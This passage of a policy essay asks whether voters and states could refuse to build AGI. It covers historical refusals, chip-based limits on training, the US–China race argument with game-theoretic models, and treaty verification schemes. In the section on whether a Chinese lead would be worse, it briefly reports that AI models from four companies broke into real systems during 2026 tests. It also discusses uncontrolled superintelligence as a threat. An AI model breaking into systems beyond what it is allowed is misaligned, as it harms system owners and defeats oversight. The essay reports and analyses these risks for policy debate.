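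An essay in The New York Review of Books reports that Truman insisted on keeping secret even the fact that the United States was considering whether to build a hydrogen bomb. When journalists began to write about it in January 1950, he pressed for a quick decision. George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, did not know how many atomic bombs his own country had. On 31 January, a committee of three recommended that Truman go ahead, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. According to one of the secretary of state's assistants, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice."

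In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) told the public that day only that the commission would "continue its work" on atomic weapons of all kinds, including the hydrogen bomb. In his letter to Lilienthal, catalogued as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he asked that officials release nothing more about the project without his approval. The United States set off its first large thermonuclear explosion in November 1952, and the first Soviet thermonuclear test followed less than a year later.

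Truman had a choice, since his own advisers had described at least two alternatives. He meant that he could not let the Soviet Union be the only country with the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, concludes that the advisers Truman overruled were basically right. York compared the American and Soviet tests and calculated that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet test, they would have had time to catch up. The essay in The New York Review of Books accepts York's technical case but argues that any president who held back alone and then saw the Soviet Union apparently succeed would have suffered very heavy political damage. It also finds no evidence that Soviet leaders hesitated. American restraint might have delayed the hydrogen bomb but probably would not have prevented it.

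Campaigners for a vote on AGI should not assume that openness would have changed Truman's decision. If voters would have punished a president for restraint, they might well have chosen the bomb themselves. The decision was also fully political, since Truman was an elected leader exercising lawful authority, although the public had no chance to discuss it first.

### When refusal works

The following table compares these cases with AGI on four conditions that might make a technology easier or harder to refuse. The ratings are rough.

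| Technology | Military value | Profit | Ease of detection | Who could build it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Unclear at the time | Large, but mostly later | Low | Many laboratories | Short pauses, then permission with rules |
| Human cloning and embryo editing | Very low | Small | Low until a birth | Many laboratories | No known clones; one scientist edited embryos that became children |
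| Zwentendorf reactor | Low | Moderate | Very high | One company | Refusal held |
| American supersonic airliner | Low | Doubtful without subsidy | Very high | A few manufacturers | Refusal held |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Almost none | Low | Dozens of states | Most states complied; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Hydrogen bomb | Very high | Almost none | High once someone tests it | Two states at first | Both states built it |
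| AGI | Potentially very high | Potentially enormous | High for big training runs, low for research | A few companies for now | Undecided |

Three conditions favoured refusing the hydrogen bomb: nobody expected to make much money from it, other countries could detect tests, and only two governments were in a position to build it soon. Its apparent military value outweighed all three. AGI may have comparable military value, and it also promises enormous profits. It has apparent peacetime uses too, whereas the commissioners could tell Truman that the hydrogen bomb had none.

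Defenders of the inevitability thesis can also argue that societies mostly refused things they could do without. Austria had other sources of electricity, airlines could keep flying slower planes, and generals with nuclear weapons did not need anthrax. Recombinant DNA was probably the most useful technology on the list apart from AGI, and everybody who considered it ended up permitting most of it. If AGI is as useful as its builders expect, it would be by far the hardest of these technologies to refuse.

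This is the best historical argument that a refusal of AGI would fail, though it relies on hindsight. Nixon did not think the SST was dispensable, and neither did the tens of thousands of workers he said would suffer. Nuclear power has been useful to many of Austria's neighbours. Six cases, chosen partly because they are famous, also can't establish a law of history. But they show that whether a refusal lasts depends on circumstances that people can partly change. Both of Austria's main parties had supported its nuclear project, for instance, but opponents of nuclear power got such projects banned in the constitution.

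Refusing AGI is also easier because nobody depends on it yet. Lovely compares it with fossil fuels, which supply 82% of the world's energy. Governments have closed many coal plants even though people needed the power, whereas refusing AGI would not require anyone to switch off the AI they already use. But this advantage shrinks as more money is invested in building AGI. Austrians heard that they couldn't waste a power station, and voters may hear the same about far more expensive data centres.

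### Scarce chips and falling costs

Ackerman's warning about basements in Belmont does not apply to AGI yet. Training an advanced AI model takes a huge amount of computation on specialised chips. Lovely calls the industry that makes these chips "absurdly monopolistic". Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A large data centre is also hard to hide because it needs land and a lot of electricity.

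A government could therefore enforce a refusal inside its own borders without watching everyone who writes software. Lovely suggests that it could make cloud computing providers halt training runs that break its rules, with a threshold that affects only developers able to spend more than $100 million on one run. A technology entrepreneur had claimed that regulating AI development was impossible "unless you control every line of written code", which Lovely says might be true if anyone could build AGI on a laptop. His proposal also partly answers the worry about giving governments too much power, since almost nobody would have to deal with the regulator. Whether other countries would do the same, and how they could use the chips to check on one another, are separate problems.

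Any given level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year, as engineers make better chips and researchers find more efficient ways to train models, so a law that covers only training runs above a fixed cost will eventually stop covering it. If a capability costs C to reach today, the cost halves every h years, and the legal threshold is L, the cost will fall to the threshold after h × log₂(C/L) years. With a threshold of $100 million, a capability that costs $1 billion now will fall below it in about 3.3 years if the cost halves every year, or about 2.2 years if it halves every eight months.

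Lawmakers could respond by lowering the threshold. A threshold of $1 million would keep covering the same capability for about ten years if the cost of reaching it halved every year, or six and a half years if it halved every eight months. But the law would also cover universities and many ordinary companies, and the data centres involved would be much easier to overlook. Refusing AGI is easiest when few can build it and others can see them trying, and both conditions would weaken.

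A ban might also slow the fall in costs, because frontier labs probably find many of their efficiency gains by running large experiments. Costs would still fall somewhat, since chipmakers would keep improving chips for other uses and researchers could keep testing ideas on small models. The hardware needed to train GPT-2 existed for years before anyone used it to train such a model. Similarly, if somebody discovers a much better training method, chips that people already own might be enough for AGI.

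Control over chips is also much weaker once a model exists, so a refusal that relies on it has to come before training. Austria could leave its reactor idle because nobody could quickly copy it. But a trained model is a file of numbers, and if its developer publishes the file or a thief steals it, other people can run the model on far less hardware than it took to train.

A few years of reliable control over large training runs could be very useful if voters want to wait until scientists can show that AGI is safe. But if voters never want AGI, their government would have to keep lowering the size at which training runs are controlled, and keep inspecting more people, for as long as the ban lasted.

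## Does competition with rivals take the choice away?

Many people who worry about AGI also believe that nobody can afford to stop building it, because a worse rival would build it instead. This is the race argument. In Washington the rival is nearly always China, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. China is trying to build AGI.
2. China will succeed if the United States stops.
3. It would be worse for China to have AGI first than for the United States to.
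4. No agreement to hold back would last.
5. So the United States has to keep building.

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that people usually debate whether to race and leave the argument's other claims in the background. Politicians often go straight to the conclusion. "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race," Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says in a clip from Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* When President Trump signed the accord with the AI companies in September 2026, he said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, the news agency IANS reported.

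Dario Amodei makes the argument more carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that not building the technology may mean that one "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Yet the essay calls for slowing down. Democracies can do so, he says in a passage quoted in the researcher Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. Trump and Amodei could therefore agree on all four premises and still disagree about speed.

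In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Only one of his reasons, that authoritarian states might build it first, depends on a race. He also believes that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Someone who believes both would want AGI built even if no other country could build it, so refuting the race argument would not be enough to change his mind.

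### How competition makes builders careless

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

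A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

A team can improve its chance of winning by taking slightly less care, but this also makes its AI slightly more likely to go wrong if it wins. It cuts precautions until the gain no longer outweighs the added danger. Its rivals do the same, until no team can do better by changing only its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if µ/(en) is 1 or more.

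If µ is 1 and enmity between the teams is at the model's maximum, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% risk of disaster. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. A higher µ also reduces the risk, because cutting corners then matters less compared with skill.

Information can make the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams can see each other's capability, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%. The more capable team always wins, but its safety level is only its lead divided by e, so it takes hardly any precautions when a rival is close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field.

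Nobody knows how to measure µ or e for OpenAI or China, so these percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how a race can make sensible people reckless, but it doesn't show that anyone has to join one, because it assumes that every team does.

### A game between two states

Now suppose that two states can each build AGI or refrain. The numbers here are only an illustration. If both refrain, each gets 2. If one builds alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 1. If at least one builds, there is also a chance p of a catastrophe that takes 20 from each state, so each loses 20p on average. The table shows one state's expected payoff.

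| | Before counting the risk | p = 5% | p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It builds, its rival refrains | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| It refrains, its rival builds | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Both build | 1 | 0 | −2 |

At a 5% risk, building is better whatever the rival does. It yields 3 instead of 2 if the rival holds back, and 0 instead of −1 if the rival builds. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and each gets 0, although each would get 2 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the race argument is most convincing here. Even a voter who would much prefer a world without AGI has a reason to vote for building it. A rival's promise to hold back would be worth little, because the rival would gain by breaking it.

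Above a 10% risk, a state does better to refrain if its rival refrains. At 15%, refraining gives it 2 and building gives it 1. If the rival builds, building is still better, giving it −2 rather than −3. Neither state wants to be the only builder, and each would build only because it feared that the other would. A state should refrain if it thinks its rival's chance of refraining is above 1/(20p − 1). This threshold is 50% when p is 15% and 20% when p is 30%, so the more dangerous AGI is, the less the states need to trust each other in order to refrain.

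All this assumes that a second builder adds no danger. A state gains 1 point by joining a rival that is already building, and loses 1 point for each five percentage points of added risk. So if a second builder raises p by more than five percentage points, refraining is better even when the rival is building. For example, if the risk is 15% with one builder and 25% with two, the state gets −4 by joining and −3 by refraining. A second builder might also lower the risk. Amodei argues that well-made AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that someone else has built carelessly. If so, a careful state has more reason to build alongside a careless one.

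The race argument therefore also depends on the premise that joining the race does not add too much danger. People who make the argument seldom state this premise.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyse a more detailed game between two states, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They vary how bad the catastrophe would be, how much the winner would gain, how far ahead the leader is and how certain the technology is. If losing control would be bad enough, a moratorium is in each state's own interest. When the states are nearly level, they race if they fear losing more than catastrophe. In some cases the leader pauses but the state behind keeps going because it sees a small chance to overtake, which is the outcome American officials worry about. Roussel and colleagues concede that the scope for a moratorium currently looks limited,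 though they think it is growing as more people come to see uncontrolled AI as dangerous.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is more hopeful. It describes a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, as in the 15% version of the game above. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. That low threshold depends on the payoffs chosen, and a government that expects to gain more from winning would need to be much more confident that its rival will hold back.

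The claim that no agreement can hold is also much weaker if the rivals face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side then wants to comply as long as the other does, so a treaty mainly has to let them check on each other, if inspectors can find a way to do that. In a prisoner's dilemma each side wants to cheat, so a treaty needs penalties.

### Is China trying to get there first?

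In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), the Brookings researcher told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and China's armed forces want it too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan that China released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore "development paths" for general AI. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led AGI project.

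The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used Wu's plan to argue that if America stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Chan says Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026.

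Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke write that there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies.

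The idea of an arms race with China has been useful to American AI companies. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race idea a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government support.

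A claim can be true even if someone profits from it, and Transformer accepts that some of the people who make this one sincerely believe it. Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously racing "in public", and a government can change its mind or keep secrets. China could also reach AGI without racing, since Chinese companies that try to match each new American model would probably get there not long after the Americans did. On this evidence, China probably has no crash programme to build AGI first, but its companies might still build it.

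A Chinese official could make the race argument against the United States with much better evidence than Americans have against China. American labs openly say they want to build AGI, they are ahead, and the US president talks about AI as a contest to be won. When Amodei proposed slowing down while keeping advanced chips from China, the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to protect American "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race story a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could become self-fulfilling. If Chinese leaders come to believe that America is racing for a decisive advantage, they may well start racing too.

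### Would China succeed if America stopped?

Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, says the gap could be as long as nine months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of only about 3%, the smallest on record. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because when most models do well on a test, the last few points can take months to gain. China Daily is state-run and has a reason to play down the gap, and so do American companies that want chip controls or subsidies.

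ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that even if the American lead is only about half a year, a longer American pause would not necessarily put China in front, because Chinese labs save a great deal of work by following American ones. They train their own models on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation, and copy techniques that American labs have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American labs held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would also have to wait six months longer to learn from them.

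The same article argues that American labs could give up a lot of computing power and still stay ahead. Each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so losing half of it would reduce progress by less than half. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so half of that would still be about eight times China's.

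American policy also affects how fast China can develop AI. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate that access to advanced chips was the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but most of the evidence indicates that those competitors are short of them. The Trump administration has nevertheless allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government isn't consistently racing.

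None of this shows that the United States could stop permanently and stay ahead. Chan told the committee that distillation does not fully explain China's progress, because Chinese researchers have made important advances of their own. Export controls have slowed China for now, he said, but have also pushed it to develop its own chip industry, which supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025. Any lead will run out if one side stops permanently and the other continues. The claim that China will succeed if America stops is therefore a weak argument against a pause of some months, but a fairly strong one against America alone permanently refusing to build AGI.

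### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

Amodei says that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would take the alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. He warns that even if these projects avoided a disaster, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026) quotes both claims in *The Race to What?* and finds them more asserted than demonstrated.

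An AI that nobody could control would be about as dangerous whichever country built it. American companies have not shown they can reliably prevent such risks, since models from four of them broke into real systems during tests in 2026. Chinese companies might be more reckless, and because they publish many of their best models for anyone to download, a dangerous one could be impossible to withdraw. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say China is taking meaningful steps on AI safety and wants to cooperate on it.

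Who has AGI matters much more if engineers can control it. A government that already censors its citizens could use AGI to make opposition almost impossible, which is a good reason to fear a Chinese victory. Katzke and Futerman reply that an American victory would also threaten democracy. A system that gave the United States a decisive advantage over China would give whoever ran it a similar advantage over other Americans, and a country racing to build it would probably do so in secret. They don't show that the dangers are equal. Americans would start with courts, elections and a free press, which might restrain whoever controlled the system, at least for a while.

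Advocates of racing also say that a lead deters attack and makes time for safety. Bauschard partly agrees about deterrence. If China develops better drones, he says, the United States needs its own drones and a defence against China's. But he asks what it means to lead in AI. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots in its factories, and success in a war depends on whether a particular weapon works against a particular defence. The United States could keep strong cyber defences and military AI without being the first to build AGI. China's nuclear weapons still deter an attack even though it has been behind in frontier AI for years.

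AGI might undermine nuclear deterrence if it could find every submarine or stop every missile. Katzke and Futerman argue that even superintelligence would give a country decisive military power only if the system's abilities grew very suddenly and it could defeat nuclear deterrence. If its abilities grew gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or interfere. But engineers would also find it hardest to keep control of a system whose abilities grew suddenly, so a race is more dangerous when winning it would bring a more decisive advantage.

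A rival that expected to lose everything might also attack first. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the front-runner. If spies can steal its work, it won't stay ahead for long, but if they can't, its rival may bomb or sabotage its data centres. Rendall and colleagues doubt that one nuclear power would start a war over another's computer research, especially while many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would grow if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

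The argument that a lead makes time for safety has some support. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams can see each other's capability, the leader becomes safer as its lead grows. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months on safety, though he admitted that the plan might be futile. If the lead were only about six and a half months, that would use up nearly all of it, and a lead of any length makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to use the time for safety.

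### When the rivals are companies

Frontier labs make the race argument about one another as well as about China, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge on safeguards. The argument may be a fair excuse for a company acting alone, but it is a poor objection to a law that also applies to its competitors.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, five hostile teams that know nothing about anyone's capability each cut their safety level to 0.2 in the hope of winning, which creates an 80% risk of disaster. None gains an advantage, because the others have cut theirs by the same amount, so each still wins one time in five. A law that made all five take complete precautions would leave those odds unchanged and remove the risk of disaster. Even a team that cared only about its own success should welcome the law, since its chance of building an AI that works would rise from 4% to 20%.

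Real companies differ more than this, and the leader might prefer to keep its advantage. Still, rival labs supported the essay in which Amodei called for a slowdown. He writes there that the law makes some kinds of coordination between companies difficult and that they will need the government's help. A legislature can provide that help within its own country, and can fine or close a company that cheats. No authority has comparable power over both the United States and China, and Rendall and colleagues accept that regulation is much harder between states.

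Competition between companies can also make them more careful. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. This probably works best for practices that are cheap and visible. It did not preserve Anthropic's own pledge to stop, which would have been very expensive to keep. Amodei also admits to a tension in the strategy, since being the leading company gives Anthropic more influence but speeds up the whole field.

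If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies, Congress could control most of it. A company might threaten to move abroad, but it would have to find data centres and advanced chips there, and the United States already restricts where many of those chips can go. Foreign competition would then be the only remaining reason not to bind the companies, and China's distance from the frontier suggests there is time for at least some delay.

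### Who should decide whether to race?

Americans could still vote on whether the United States builds AGI, how fast and with what safeguards, even if the race argument is sound and China would build it anyway. Voters who accepted the argument would have a good reason to choose building, but they would still be making a choice. Legislatures vote on defence budgets because rivals have armies, and hardly anyone thinks that the budget is therefore not a political decision.

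The race argument also depends on how people compare different disasters. Katzke and Futerman imagine that American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If the leaders think Chinese dominance would be as bad as human extinction, they will build. But suppose China could control its system, and a voter thinks Chinese dominance would be 40% as bad as extinction. For her, the expected harm of refraining is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, compared with 0.1 for building. She would refrain, even though she agrees with her leaders about every probability.

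People have disagreed before about whether it is better to submit to an enemy or risk human extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk an atomic bomb ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. Neither intelligence agencies nor engineers have any special authority to choose between these views.

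Legislators could make the decision even though some of the evidence about China is secret, because they already consider classified intelligence when they decide on weapons. A long public debate might use up a short lead, but a lead that would vanish during a few months of debate is too small to protect anyone for long. Even if secrecy and speed mean the president should decide, as Truman did about the hydrogen bomb, that would be a political judgement by someone voters can remove, and it would not give Anthropic or OpenAI the right to decide.

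A public that accepted the race argument could also set conditions, such as how large a lead the country needs before it slows down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said the lead is only six to nine months, so "every month counts". Unless someone names a figure, advocates of racing can say it is too soon to slow down however large the lead is. A law could set that figure and end permission to build at full speed once the country reached it, or once there was good evidence that China had stopped.

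## Could rival states decide together?

The race argument is much weaker if rivals can make an agreement that lasts. If the United States and China both promised not to build AGI, and each could see that the other was keeping its promise, neither would have to build it for fear of the other.

Such a deal needs a limit clear enough for both sides to recognize a breach. Each side must be able to detect a breach in time to respond, have a response available, and prefer the deal to racing. In the two-state game, mutual restraint became stable once the risk of catastrophe rose above 10%, so the prospects for a deal depend heavily on how dangerous leaders think AGI is. Rendall and colleagues point out that rivals do share one interest, since no state gains if another loses control of a superintelligence.

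### A limit on training

One of the most detailed treaty drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published in November 2025. It limits AI training by the number of arithmetic operations used, measured in FLOP. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods on an approved list. Developers could use no more than 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site.

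These limits are very strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of R1. The MIRI researchers set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight, two of which set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than the draft's.

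As with any fixed limit, better algorithms would gradually weaken this one. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that such improvements cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a legal training run could achieve what takes 243 times as much computation today. The draft would also ban research into better ways of training general AI. Its enforcers would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spying. MIRI's researchers think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

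The restriction on research is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since researchers don't need a data centre to come up with ideas. The MIRI researchers admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually be dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those instead.

### Counting chips

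New chips are fairly easy to count because few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could follow each AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if the tracking failed. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. Inspectors would also need access to factories in China, where the chip industry is growing.

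Response times can also help to show where a chip is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check that times a chip's replies to a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Governments could test this on exported chips before they needed it for a treaty. But the check only works on chips that reply, and anyone cheating would disconnect theirs.

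Finding chips that are already hidden is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has linked only about 15% of the total to specific buildings. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would still be missing.

Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 or more H100 chips by its cooling equipment. Smaller data centres look like other buildings. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would need to complete an illegal training run, assuming its chips run at half their rated speed.

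| H100s at the hidden site | What it looks like from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 8 months | 640 years |
| 1,000 | A building with coolers like a hospital's | 23 days | 64 years |
| 10,000 | A small building with an unusually large cooling plant | 2 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | A very large data centre | 6 hours | 8 months |

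A strict limit is therefore much harder to police than a loose one. Someone could break the treaty with a single container under MIRI's ceiling, but would need a site that is very difficult to conceal under the looser one. But breaking the strict limit would do less harm. With today's methods, a run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model weaker than many that people already use, so inspectors could miss some small breaches without disaster. Such breaches become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

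Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not completely rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. Their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single study of public images. Intelligence agencies may be able to find more, but a government that wanted to conceal a site would also hide it better than the owners in that study, who weren't trying to hide theirs.

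### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. The simplest check is to switch them off and make sure they stay off. But the MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish a data centre running those models for customers from one training a new model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check whether states are keeping an agreement on AI. Chips could keep secure records of their own activity. Separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, or measure the chips' power use. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

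The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. An engineer in a secret programme might stay silent out of loyalty or fear of prison. Baker and colleagues expect that, until much more research is done, a determined government could get round the methods based on chips and devices. They also warn that verification could expose trade secrets and concentrate power in whoever runs it.

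Some of the missing devices may be cheap to develop. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording a digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. An auditor could later demand the original data and check that it matched the fingerprint, without either country having to trust the other's processors. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

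Proving what happened during a large training run is further off. An inspector could repeat part of the run and check whether the results match, but a developer might prepare data designed to pass the test. Mathematical proofs would be more secure. However, *Training Witnesses* (2026) reports that existing certificates of training computation cover only tiny models, and *OVIG* (2026) reports that proof systems still require too many resources for routine use on large ones.

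Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. So a treaty could probably begin before the best tools were ready, if both governments let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Countries that suspect each other of spying would find this hard to accept.

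### Responding in time

Detecting a breach is useful only if somebody can respond to it. The MIRI draft starts with diplomacy and sanctions, then allows countries to disrupt a dangerous project by other means, which presumably include sabotage or force. That threat might frighten a small country, but neither the United States nor China is likely to bomb the other's data centres. Between them, the more believable threat is that if one cheats, the other will start building again.

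For that threat to work, the victim must find out before it is too far behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At first the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because it could no longer copy the leader's new discoveries. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and after two years the follower could catch up in less than six months.

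As the time to respond shrinks, each side has to monitor the other more closely, until the monitoring costs more than the deal is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the deal could last nearly 32 months, but if monitoring cost twice as much, the deal would not be worth signing. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so these numbers are not forecasts. Still, the example gives reason to doubt that a long pause, such as the five-year one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, would last.

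A treaty could slow Gan's clock by limiting chip production, as the MIRI draft would. Governments could also destroy the chips they already have. The MIRI researchers estimate that a cheater might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they rejected destroying chips because it would also take away the AI that people use now.

A country may also want to leave an agreement openly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice, about the time it took to build the fastest-constructed frontier data centre. An exit clause weakens the treaty, but governments may refuse to sign without one, and it would let later voters reconsider.

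### How far nuclear arms control is a guide

The Cold War shows that enemies can limit weapons they both badly want, and fear helped them do it. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more, and that governments later accepted international inspections they might otherwise have thought too costly or intrusive. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, several nuclear treaties included serious arrangements for checking compliance. AI chips, like enriched uranium, are expensive, hard to make and possible to count.

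But nuclear inspectors measure physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could tell one type of missile from another by the neutrons it gave off. No instrument can measure how dangerous an AI model is in a way that all experts would accept. A chip treaty would measure computation instead, but computation is an increasingly poor guide to capability. Unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, the computation needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds every year as algorithms improve.

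The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has also so far survived failures that an AGI treaty might not. It has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built bombs anyway. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, as the MIRI researchers fear, an AGI treaty could not fail even once without risking that outcome. Someone who expects AGI to be dangerous but containable could accept a treaty about as reliable as the nuclear one.

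Rivals could also agree to build the technology together. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews similar ideas for AI, including a proposal for a joint laboratory that would be the only one allowed to train models using more than 10²³ FLOP. Such a laboratory would remove the reason to race, but the governments would have to agree on who controlled it. Rendall and colleagues expect some of the same obstacles that defeated the atomic plans.

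### The letter from inside the labs

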